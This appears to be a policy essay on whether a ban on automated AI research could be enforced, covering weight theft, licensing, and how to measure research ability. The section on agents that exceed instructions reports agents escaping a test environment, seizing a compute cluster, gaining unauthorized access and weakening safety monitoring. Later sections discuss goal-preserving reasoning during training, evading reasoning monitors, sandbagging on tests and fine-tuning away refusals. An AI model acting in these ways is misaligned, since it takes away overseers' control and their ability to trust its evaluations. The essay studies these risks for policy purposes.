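Barnett, a MIRI researcher, notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. This is a reason to doubt that a thief would need a great many chips to use stolen weights, as supporters of licensing could argue.

His figures allow a rough estimate of how many copies a thief could run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can just about hold the weights. A model also needs memory for its work in progress, so 16 chips per copy is a safer assumption. One copy can serve many users or agents at once. The table is based on an assumed 20 per copy, and on the assumption that training a new frontier model takes 100,000 chips 90 days, or nine million chip-days.

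| Chips | Copies of the stolen model | Agents at work | Time to train a new frontier model on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 20 | About 1,500 years |
| 1,000 | 62 | 1,240 | About 25 years |
| 10,000 | 625 | 12,500 | About 2.5 years |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 125,000 | 90 days |

These estimates are accurate to within a factor of several at best. The leading companies' private models may be larger than the open ones, and each cluster could run only a third as many copies of a model three times as large.

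A thief with 16 chips is no threat to the frontier, but one with 1,000 might be. Half of those chips could run about 620 agents and the other half could run the agents' experiments. If each experiment took half an hour on one chip, as in the project by Chen and colleagues, the agents could complete 24,000 a day, or nearly 40 each. Results from such small experiments often fail to hold for large models, but the thief would have a sizeable research program without a large training run. Barnett expects a model that can automate AI research to drive rapid progress in methods in this way.

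Better methods would reduce the number of chips needed. To train a frontier model in one year instead of 25, the thief would have to make training about 25 times as efficient. Barnett cites estimates of efficiency gains ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A 25-fold gain would take about three years at the lowest rate and less than ten months at the highest. Those rates are for a whole industry with far more chips, so a thief working alone would probably be slower. But the thief could use published methods, and training the stolen model further would take much less computing than starting from nothing.

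Chip controls could therefore hold back a criminal gang for years, as long as they also covered rented chips. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips it accessed through cloud services in Thailand. The controls do much less against a large state, which is the thief most able both to steal the weights and to use them. IFP estimates that China has about a tenth as much AI computing as the United States, which is still far more than 1,000 chips.

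RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility at security level 5 for running finished models, with strict separation between its parts and some one-way data links. IFP quotes RAND's estimates that a trial version would cost $37–50 million and one large enough for a big organization $277–345 million. A leading AI company could afford that. But the design protects a model only once it is finished and inside. A thief could steal it earlier, while researchers are training it, moving it between machines or studying it. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that reaching level 5 without losing productivity would take unprecedented coordination among AI companies, data centre operators and governments.

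A regulator could require developers to put this protection in place before they train a research-capable model. That would remove most of the risk of theft without a permanent ban, although it would be a temporary ban until a developer met the standard.

### A holder who changes purpose

A thief has to assemble chips, data and staff to make use of stolen weights, but a licence holder may already have these resources. How easily a licence holder could start forbidden research therefore depends on what its ordinary business already uses.

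| What AI research needs | A bank that runs the model to maintain its software | An AI company licensed for alignment research and customer service |
|---|---|---|
| A research-capable model | Has it | Has it |
| Chips | Enough for a few copies | Tens of thousands |
| Training code and data | Little or none | Has them |
| People who can judge the results | Few | Hundreds |
| Steps left to take | Months of buying and hiring | New instructions and new tests |

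A manager at an AI company could move a team of agents from alignment research to capabilities research in an afternoon by giving them different tests. The switch would require no new equipment or contracts, so an inspector would have to detect it from what the chips were doing. The company might also describe the experiments as safety research.

A limit on chips works well for the bank. With 160 chips it could run ten copies of the model, which should be plenty for its software, but on the assumptions above it would need about 150 years to train a frontier model. The same limit would put the AI company out of business, because serving customers takes huge numbers of chips. Computing limits can therefore make it fairly safe to license ordinary users, but they reduce the risk least with developers, the licence holders most likely to want to improve the model.

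However, a company that earns billions from a licensed model would risk all of that income by breaking the terms, and hundreds of its employees would know about the violation. Barnett suggests protecting employees who report violations and placing inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. These measures would probably deter most companies most of the time. They would be least effective in a close race, when a manager might believe that a few months of forbidden research would put the company permanently ahead.

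Withdrawing the licence, the last step, is a limited penalty because the company might keep a hidden copy of the model. Barnett points out that normal training puts copies on many machines and saves intermediate versions, and that a developer could secretly keep a copy far more easily than an outsider could steal one. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A company that lost its licence could still be forced to stop serving customers, whose use of the model is visible, but perhaps not to give up the model.

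Another possible safeguard is a model that refuses to do AI research. Refusals are an obstacle to someone who can only send the model questions, but only a small one to a holder who can train it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that further training on ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model is old, and the experiment concerned other harmful requests, so the price for a current model might be quite different. But requests for AI research look much like requests for ordinary programming, which should make it harder to train a model to refuse the first without also refusing the second.

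Some safeguards, such as Fable 5's limit on AI development, come from a system that is separate from the weights and checks requests. Anyone who ran the weights on their own computers could leave that system out. Refusals and filters are therefore worth requiring when a developer sells access over the internet, but the requirement would achieve very little with holders who have their own copies of the weights.

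Governments are the hardest holders to control because they write the licences. A government that wanted faster AI research could issue itself a permit, change the rules in secret or take over a company's operations in an emergency. In the United States, the Defense Production Act already lets the president require companies to put certain government orders ahead of other customers' orders. No government is known to have seized a model to speed up AI research, so this danger is inferred from governments' incentives, which would be strong if officials thought a rival was about to pull ahead.

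A government could repeal a capability-based ban, but it would then need months to train a research-capable model, and during that time legislators, courts and foreign governments could respond. Barnett warns that this delay could help less than it seems to, since governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand and refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

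In 2026 several developers admitted that their own agents had taken serious actions without permission. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July were several unreleased models working together. IFP reports that they took over one of the company's own computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations on three occasions during testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported a similar but less elaborate case. In October, ABC News reported two more cases at OpenAI, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

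These incidents show that telling an agent what it may do does not reliably limit what it does. A licence is largely a set of such limits. A licence for "software maintenance only" offers little protection by itself if the agent will break into another company's computers to finish a task.

The reports don't show that any model wants to build a successor. An agent that oversteps a task does so because a forbidden action helps with that task. Once the task is finished, or an easier way exists, it has no further reason to break the rule. An agent that wanted to build successors would keep trying to do so across unrelated tasks, including ones where a stronger model would be no use, and none of the reports describes this.

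The two can still have the same result. Suppose the bank tells its agents to reduce software errors as far as possible. An agent might work out that a better model would find more errors, and use the bank's chips to train a copy of itself further. It would then be doing unlicensed AI research just to reduce software errors. The bank has only 160 chips, which would limit the damage unless the agent found more elsewhere. The takeover of the cluster at OpenAI is therefore the most worrying detail of the July incident. OpenAI's agents had a different aim, but a large cluster is what a model would most need to build a successor.

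Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reports in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned during training about how its behaviour would affect later models. It did so unprompted, and appeared to be trying to protect goals that it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warns that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them.

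GLM-5.3 only occasionally reasoned about influencing the next version from inside a training run, and doing that is different from starting a research project to build one. The finding still shows a gap in licensing, because the behaviour occurs during training, before there is a finished system to license and before rules on use apply. A regulator could require tests and records during training, or a legislature could ban the training altogether.

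Supervision can reduce the danger from overstepping. The bank could give its agents access only to the programs they maintain, and require a person's approval before they use more computing power. IFP adds that developers could test new models inside a highly secure data centre, since the security that keeps thieves out also helps to keep a model in. But a model has to leave the test facility to be useful to a bank, and IFP worries that automated research could improve models faster than companies can improve their monitoring.

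If supervision failed badly enough, people might be unable to recover. Barnett considers a future model that could find its own computers, copy itself to them and adapt when people tried to shut it down. He cites a RAND study of extreme responses, including electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and an attempt to shut down the internet worldwide, and thinks even these might fail. No reported incident has come near this. Some supporters of a ban are unwilling to wait for clearer evidence about models' goals because recovery might be impossible.

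### Would an AI want a stronger successor?

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, offers the best argument that a model would not start such research to make itself stronger. He wrote it in May 2024, when models were still poor at AI research. His reason, again, is that a weaker AI would fear a stronger one much as people do. (By "fear" he means only that the AI would act as if it were afraid.)

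He imagines an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a more capable AI and gives it the same scoring rule, which rewards each system for the clips it makes itself. The new AI then has a reason to take the old one's steel. The old AI could avoid this by giving both a single shared score, but another problem would remain. Training can make a system value something that merely tended to accompany the reward. The old AI may have come to value bending metal, and the new one may discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The new system would make more paper clips but be a disaster by the old one's standards.

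Something similar happened in a real experiment that Salib describes. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key, in a game that always had more chests than keys. The AI learned to value keys, so when they moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting every key, although half of them were now worthless.

On Salib's account, what an AI does depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the danger in a stronger system, building one, and ensuring that the stronger system shares its goals. An AI that can build a stronger system before it sees the danger will do so, while one that sees the danger first will wait until it can control the result. Salib thinks seeing the danger comes first, because almost anyone can follow the argument for it, few people can advance AI, and nobody knows how to guarantee a stronger system's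 goals. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at around human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AIs.

Readers of a shorter version that Salib posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, objected, among other things, that an AI has safer ways to become more powerful. It could run on faster chips, train narrow tools to help it, or make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each job. Salib agreed that some upgrades carry less risk but thought they were less likely to bring dramatic gains. The chip estimate above gives some reason to doubt that the gains would be smaller, since going from 20 agents to 125,000 would make a model far more powerful without changing its weights. His full paper contains a partial answer, which is that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways their members did not intend.

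Another reader suggested that an AI could change itself in small steps and restore a backup if its goals began to shift. Salib replied that by then the altered AI would have the new goals and would not want to go back. The reply is persuasive if the altered AI alone decides whether to restore the backup, but less so if the original keeps running and controls the process, as a cautious AI might arrange.

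Salib's argument also depends on nearly every capable AI holding back, since one exception could be enough. He thinks AIs might manage this better than people, because they could show one another their code and there would be few of them at first. The second reason is weaker now that developers run many thousands of agents, though most are copies of a few models and might all reach the same decision.

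Salib largely concedes the most damaging reply, which is that people can push AI forward whatever an AI would prefer, and can do so with narrow systems that cannot recognise the danger. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. If Sonnet 5 had reason to fear a stronger model, that did not stop the work. Apollo's finding complicates the matter further. A model that cares what goals its successors have might avoid building them, as Salib expects, or it might take part to influence those goals.

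Salib's argument is a good reason to lower the estimated chance that a model will seek out forbidden research to become stronger. But it is no reason to worry less about agents that overstep ordinary tasks, or about a thief or manager who tells the model to start that research.

### The strongest ground for a ban

The risk of theft by a state is a stronger argument for a capability-based ban than the risk of misuse or of a model pursuing its own goals. Several independent observers think a state could steal the weights now, and Anthropic concedes that a state would have a significant chance of gaining access to its strongest model's dangerous abilities. The thief would have enough chips to use the model for research and would be beyond any regulator's reach, whereas inspectors and courts could still act against a company that misused its own model. The evidence about models' goals has more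 alarming implications but is much less settled, and supervision has not yet been fairly tested against models with such goals.

Misuse by a government comes second for a similar reason, since no one could enforce the licence against the holder. It ranks lower because there are no reported cases and because the same government could also repeal the ban.

The argument from theft holds only while security is too weak to stop a state, so a legislature persuaded by it should be willing to reconsider the ban once developers can train and run models at security level 5. The argument also works only if the ban takes effect before anyone trains the model, since Barnett rates creating such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

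It also works much better for an international ban than for a national one. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones. If only the United States gave up research-capable models, Chinese developers would have nothing to steal, but they could catch up with the American frontier in about eight months and then try to pass it, though more slowly without American models to learn from. The ban would delay the danger by perhaps a year or two and move it to a country where American inspectors have no access.

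## Whether the ability to do AI research can be measured and singled out

If a ban has to take effect before anyone trains a research-capable model, regulators must be able to recognise such a model, and preferably to predict when one will emerge. They need a test that holds up in court and a score at which the ban begins. Evaluators now have several tests of research ability, but the same model can appear to be a strong researcher on one test and do no better than chance on another.

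### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) of the evaluation group METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers timed experts on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones, and compared those times with how well models did on the same tasks.

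For each model, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators then fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the time a person needs. A simple version is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is always one half. Suppose b is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours. The model then has an 80% chance on a task of just under 7 hours, a 90% chance on one of 3 hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A law that said "able to do 27-hour tasks" without giving a success rate would therefore be close to meaningless.

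*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

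The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks really take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But people differ widely in speed, and a consistent error as large as that difference would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

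Long tasks are the main problem for measurement. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, its time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the law had set a limit of 40 hours, the regulator could have cited that interval to argue that the model might be over the limit, and the developer to argue that it might be under.

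METR has since added longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. If two experts each attempt 50 tasks of 160 hours, they work 16,000 hours in total. At $150 an hour, the rate for researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues, one version of one test would cost $2.4 million.

The same proportional increase in human time does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI systems, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, METR's assumption of a steady relationship between human time and difficulty held up fairly well, which mildly supports a legal threshold measured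 in tens of hours.

### Research tasks and research judgement

METR chose tasks that a computer can mark, but real research is messier, and models do worse at it. OpenAI estimates that when its researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. They completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, so their time horizon on this work is probably around two hours, less than a tenth of METR's top figure. That is an average, and performance varies widely between types of task.

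The gap is larger at higher success rates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His method, which converts scores on a general index of ability into time horizons, may account for some of this. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, which would lower the success rate of even a perfect researcher. But these problems probably don't explain all of a 33-fold gap, which suggests that a threshold in hours means little unless the law also names the tasks.

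*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of general ability.

Models' judgement is weaker still. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that developers train models heavily on work a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and that such training is much harder for skills like choosing a research direction.

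*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests research judgement directly. A model reads 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one in each pair. In August the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing, but it is too far below the human estimate for the difference to be luck.

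Sarah Wang reran the test in November on three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near chance. Astra's score may be bad luck, or the model may consistently favor proposals that experts don't.

### How developers classify their own models

GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that did worse than guessing, is also the first that OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, falls short of that level. Astra's two results are compatible, because a model can match a very good mid-career engineer, as High requires, without choosing which research to do. But a regulator would classify Astra differently depending on which test it used.

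The High rating also implies that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was below the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, three days before the company announced that it had an automated research intern. The lower rating fits that announcement, because an intern who carries out well-defined tasks is less useful than a mid-career engineer. OpenAI published figures with the announcement showing that, in the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A good engineer would need less help, so these figures also fit the lower rating.

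That card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) were published 75 days apart, so a ban at the High level would have allowed the earlier release and forbidden the update to it. The newer card has sections on tests for the Critical level in biology and cyberattack. For self-improvement, it has a section on tests for High but none for Critical, the level closest to what a capability-based ban would forbid.

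Anthropic's threshold depends partly on whether AI has doubled the speed of progress, which seems easier to measure than ability. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its review of the company, estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the change. Cotra, who works at METR, takes this to mean that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. But the range includes values both below and above a doubling, so the estimate can't establish whether it has.

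A court would find this evidence awkward to use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations, which would remain a problem even if a regulator got the legal power to see everything.

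### A threshold in hours

Suppose a legislature accepted METR's test anyway, drew a line at a certain time horizon, and banned models above it. The number of months until a model crosses the line is 3.6 × log₂(line ÷ current horizon). With a current horizon of 27 hours, a line at 40 hours is about 2 months away. The last two columns of the table show what happens if METR's figure is too low or too high by the factor of 2.3 from the reanalysis.

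| Line | Months until crossed, from 27 hours | If the true horizon is 62 hours | If the true horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 2 | Already crossed | 6 |
| 80 hours | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 22 | 18 | 27 |

AI capabilities can grow considerably before a law takes effect. The UK bill was introduced 66 days before the date set for its first full debate. At METR's rate, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to 41 hours in that period. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to get from a proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024.

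If a ban took 18 months to pass, the horizon would double five times, from 27 hours to 864. Models would pass a 160-hour threshold nine months before it took effect, even if it looked cautious when the sponsors wrote it, and customers would already depend on those models. Progress could slow down, though a legislature would be unwise to count on that. METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and at that pace models would reach 160 hours in 18 months instead of nine.

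The law could instead let a regulator set the line and move it quickly. That solves the problem of speed, but it gives the most important decision in the law to an official whom companies can lobby. The law could also ban models above the current frontier immediately and let the regulator permit them one at a time. This would remove the need for a forecast, but the law would still need a way to tell which models were above the frontier.

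### Tools and computing budgets

A model's test score depends on both the model and how it is used. The model may have a search engine, a place to run code, written advice on how to approach the task, and enough computing power for one attempt or a thousand. Changing any of these can change the score, even if the model's weights stay the same.

OpenAI's agents succeed 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models. Suppose an agent gets ten attempts, and an automatic check can recognise a working answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. In practice, agents tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The calculation also applies only where such a check exists, which is one more reason that agents' judgement lags behind their coding.

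Developers can afford many attempts. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some OpenAI researchers run up bills as high as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing as outsiders do. If a regulator tested a model on a $100 budget and found it harmless, the result would not apply to the developer's own use of it.

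The Sanders-Casar phrase "can easily be modified" raises the same problem, because a regulator has to decide how much money, time and skill a modification can take and still count as easy. A high limit makes the test expensive and covers ordinary models that only a large company could turn into AI researchers, while a low limit misses modifications that such a company could make. The regulator could vary the limit with the number of chips the model's holder has, but then the same weights would be legal at a bank and illegal at OpenAI, and the law would no longer ban a kind of model.

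### Permitted systems in combination

Models that each seem harmless when tested alone might be able to do research together. A research cycle might consist of proposing an idea, writing the code, running the experiment and judging the result. A general model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete the cycle 41% of the time (0.8^4). Four specialized models that can each do only one step, with a 95% success rate, would each score zero on the full cycle if tested alone, but together they would complete it 81% of the time.

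The draft rule discussed earlier counts linked tools as one model, which is the right principle but hard to apply in advance. Among 100 permitted models there are 161,700 possible groups of three, and a regulator can't test them all. The regulator could test the combinations that companies sell or use, and make each developer declare its own. A company that linked its tools in secret would then be breaking the law. But to catch it, inspectors would have to find out what it was doing with permitted systems, which is the same work an activity-based ban requires.

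### Models that hold back

Tests can also miss abilities that a model has but doesn't show. According to OpenAI's summary, as quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding shows that it hid any research ability. But a model that can recognise a test could deliberately do badly on it, and evaluators would have trouble telling this from a real lack of ability.

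Developers may be a bigger problem for measurement than models. Companies currently have good reason to get the best performance from their models, because high scores attract customers and investors. Under a capability-based ban, a high score would make the product illegal. A company could train its model to perform poorly on tasks that resemble the official test, or put little effort into the instructions and tools it gave the model for the test. Volkswagen, which had a similar incentive under emissions rules, programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner when they detected a laboratory test.

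A regulator could keep its test tasks secret and briefly train a copy of the model on research problems to see how much it improved. To do this, the regulator would need staff as good as the developer's and access to the model's weights. Even then, only a good score would be conclusive, because a model that scored poorly might still have an ability the regulator had failed to find.

### The overlap with ordinary programming

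The hardest part is singling out the ability to do AI research. When OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' agents in January by kind of work, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. A model learns to write that code and to write software for a bank from the same examples and with much the same training.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), evaluators randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a good way to compare how useful two models are without having to determine what either could do alone. But the task doesn't isolate AI research ability, because speeding up slow programs is also routine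 work for a programmer at an online shop. A model that lost the ability to do it would be less useful to that programmer as well as to AI researchers.

A regulator could test models on tasks that only AI researchers do, such as designing a training procedure. A model might then fail because it lacked a few facts about machine learning, and pass after reading some textbooks. Developers could try to make a model legal by removing those facts, but the model could learn them again.

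A test of research judgement would distinguish research ability from programming ability better than a coding test would, although a chemist would also want a model with good research judgement. But if the law covered only models that choose research directions as well as experts do, no current model would clearly meet the definition, including those that write most of their developers' code. That might be the correct result for a ban on fully automated research, since people still supply the missing judgement. However, judgement could improve suddenly, and the models that then met the definition might already be used by millions of customers for programming. A programming test has the opposite fault, because it would cover the models those customers use now.

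### Computing power as a stand-in

MIRI's draft treaty limits the computing used in training because ability is so hard to test. Its limit for new models is 10^24 arithmetic operations. A training run at that limit would take about 29 days on 1,000 AI chips if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. An inspector can check compliance before the model exists, using the number of chips and how long they ran, and a model can't affect the result by deliberately underperforming on a test.

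But training compute becomes a worse stand-in for ability every year. If efficiency triples yearly, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after two years a developer could stay under the limit and still train a model as good as one that takes 9 × 10^24 operations today. To hold ability steady, the regulator would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10^23 by then. At the highest rate Barnett cites, 60-fold a year, the regulator would have to cut it even further within the first year.

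Limits on training compute also don't count the compute used to run a model, and a weaker model can make up for some of its weakness by attempting a problem ten times. Distillation poses a similar problem, because a developer can train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs without repeating the large training run.

A computing limit is no better than a programming test at singling out AI research. A model that generates video may take as much computing as one that writes code, and the limit treats them alike. This is acceptable for MIRI's treaty, which aims to stop general progress toward superintelligence. But a legislature that wanted to forbid only automated AI research would ban much else if it used such a limit.

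Training compute works better as a trigger for closer examination. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but lets the developer argue otherwise. A capability-based ban could likewise presume that models above a certain size can do research, and require the developer to show that a particular model can't. The developer would pay for the testing, and most small developers would be spared. Developers would also bear the risk of weak tests, since a company that could not prove its model harmless could not release it. But the regulator would still need a way to catch small models that did research well.

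### Defining the ban by what people fear

Legislators could avoid choosing a number by forbidding the outcome itself. The Sanders-Casar bill does this in part by banning systems capable of disempowering humanity, and ControlAI's draft does it by defining superintelligence according to the damage it could do to national security. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernandez objects that regulation has to work before the harm occurs. A company needs to know in advance whether its next model is legal, and a prosecutor can't wait for a catastrophe to prove that the model was illegal. Hernandez wants the law to forbid specific, recognisable steps toward the danger instead.

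One reply is that the law already punishes people for creating a risk, as when a court convicts someone of dangerous driving even though there was no crash. But judges know from long experience which kinds of driving kill people. No model has ever disempowered humanity, so they would have no such experience to draw on, and the trial would become a dispute between expert witnesses.

A better reply is that precise definitions have weaknesses too. A company can build a model that scores just under the threshold, or find a dangerous method that the list of forbidden steps leaves out. A 160-hour threshold could also be obsolete before it took effect, while "capable of disempowering humanity" would still mean the same thing in ten years. Broad wording is therefore useful as a backstop, even if it can't guide a company's daily decisions.

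ControlAI's draft uses both, since it adds listed skills and accelerants to its broad definition of superintelligence. Hernandez's objection is weaker for automated AI research than for extinction, because evaluators can watch a model do research without endangering anyone. But they don't yet agree on how much of that research a model can do.

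## Whether using AI to improve AI can be defined and detected

An activity-based ban avoids the need to measure what a model could do, but it needs a boundary between forbidden research and the ordinary use of AI tools. Inspectors must also be able to tell when a company has crossed that boundary. Defining the boundary and detecting violations are both difficult because most AI research now uses AI in some way.

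### Six uses of AI under three rules

Consider six uses of AI, roughly in order of how much people leave to the machine:

1. An engineer at an AI company starts typing a function, and a model suggests the rest.
2. A program searches for good training settings, such as the learning rate.
3. A model writes problems and answers that a newer model trains on.
4. An agent plans and runs experiments to test a researcher's idea.
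5. An agent decides which ideas the company should pursue.
6. An AI system designs the chips that will train later models.

The strictest boundary would be an any-use rule, which would forbid any use of AI to speed up AI research. The IFP report discussed earlier, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), defines automated AI research this broadly but doesn't propose banning it. The material autonomy test in ControlAI's draft for the UK is narrower, because it covers only research whose aims or methods an AI shapes without a person's prior approval. A third option is a speed limit, which would restrict how fast a company's models improve, however the company does the work. Fist and colleagues mention a cap on improvement over time as one possible threshold.

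The table's last column gives an invented figure for how much each use speeds up progress. Suppose the speed limit is twice the pace the company would manage without AI.

| Use | Any-use rule | UK autonomy test | Speed-up (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Code completion | Forbids | Allows | 1.1 times |
| 2. Search over settings | Forbids, if the program counts as AI | Allows | 1.05 times |
| 3. AI-written training data | Forbids | Allows, if a person sets the topics and method | 1.2 times |
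| 4. Agent testing a person's idea | Forbids | Allows, if a person approves the plan | 1.3 times |
| 5. Agent choosing the agenda | Forbids | Allows, if a person approves the agenda | 1.2 times |
| 6. AI design of chips | Forbids | Allows, if a person approves the aims and methods | None until the chips exist |

Breaches of the any-use rule are the easiest to prove, because a single log entry is enough. But the rule would forbid code completion even when an engineer checks every line, and its scope would depend on what counts as AI. ControlAI's draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. A program that tries every learning rate on a list doesn't meet that definition, but one that uses earlier results to pick the next rate might, even though its developers wrote the rule it follows. Companies could also break the any-use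 rule by accident, because they train models on web pages, many of which now contain AI-written text.

The autonomy test is harder to apply when the work changes along the way. A researcher who asks a model for a million algebra problems has set the aim and the method. If the model studies a newer model's mistakes and decides which problems to write next, it is influencing the method, and a person would have to approve each material change. An agent testing a researcher's idea may also find a fault in the data, drop a comparison or choose a different measure. Section 6 of the draft doesn't say how large such a change must be to start a new "material stage".

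A speed limit avoids these questions, but it doesn't make any particular use illegal. In the example, the first four uses together multiply the pace of progress by 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.2 × 1.3, or about 1.8, which is under the limit. Adding the agent that chooses the agenda raises this to about 2.2. Giving up code completion is the smallest single cut that brings the company back under the limit, to 1.97. The company could then keep the agent, which leaves people the least control, by dropping a use they supervise closely.

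A speed limit also acts late, particularly on chip design, because a new chip typically takes years to reach a data centre. A regulator would need a more precise measure of progress than METR's estimate for Anthropic.

### Approval as a loophole

The UK draft would require only that a person approve each material stage in advance, so a company could let an agent set its whole research agenda if an employee signed it first.

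Section 5 of the draft, on dangerous skills, covers token human approval. It counts an AI as acting independently if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", if people only supply resources or carry out the system's instructions, or if they otherwise lack meaningful control over the steps that matter. Section 6, on automated research, has no such wording.

Suppose a company has 100 agents working around the clock, and each starts a new material stage every two hours. The agents would need 1,200 approvals a day. One employee working an eight-hour day could give each plan 24 seconds. Reviewing each plan for ten minutes would take 25 such employees.

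A prosecutor could argue that a 24-second glance isn't approval, since Parliament can't have meant to create a ban that a company could avoid by having one person click a mouse. The company would reply that the drafters knew how to exclude perfunctory involvement, because they did so one section earlier. English courts also tend to resolve real doubt about the scope of a crime in the defendant's favour, so the company might well win.

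Approvals could be too broad as well as too quick. A manager might approve a list of 300 methods for improving a model's coding and leave the agents to work through it for months. Section 6 requires approval only from "a natural person", who need not understand the research.

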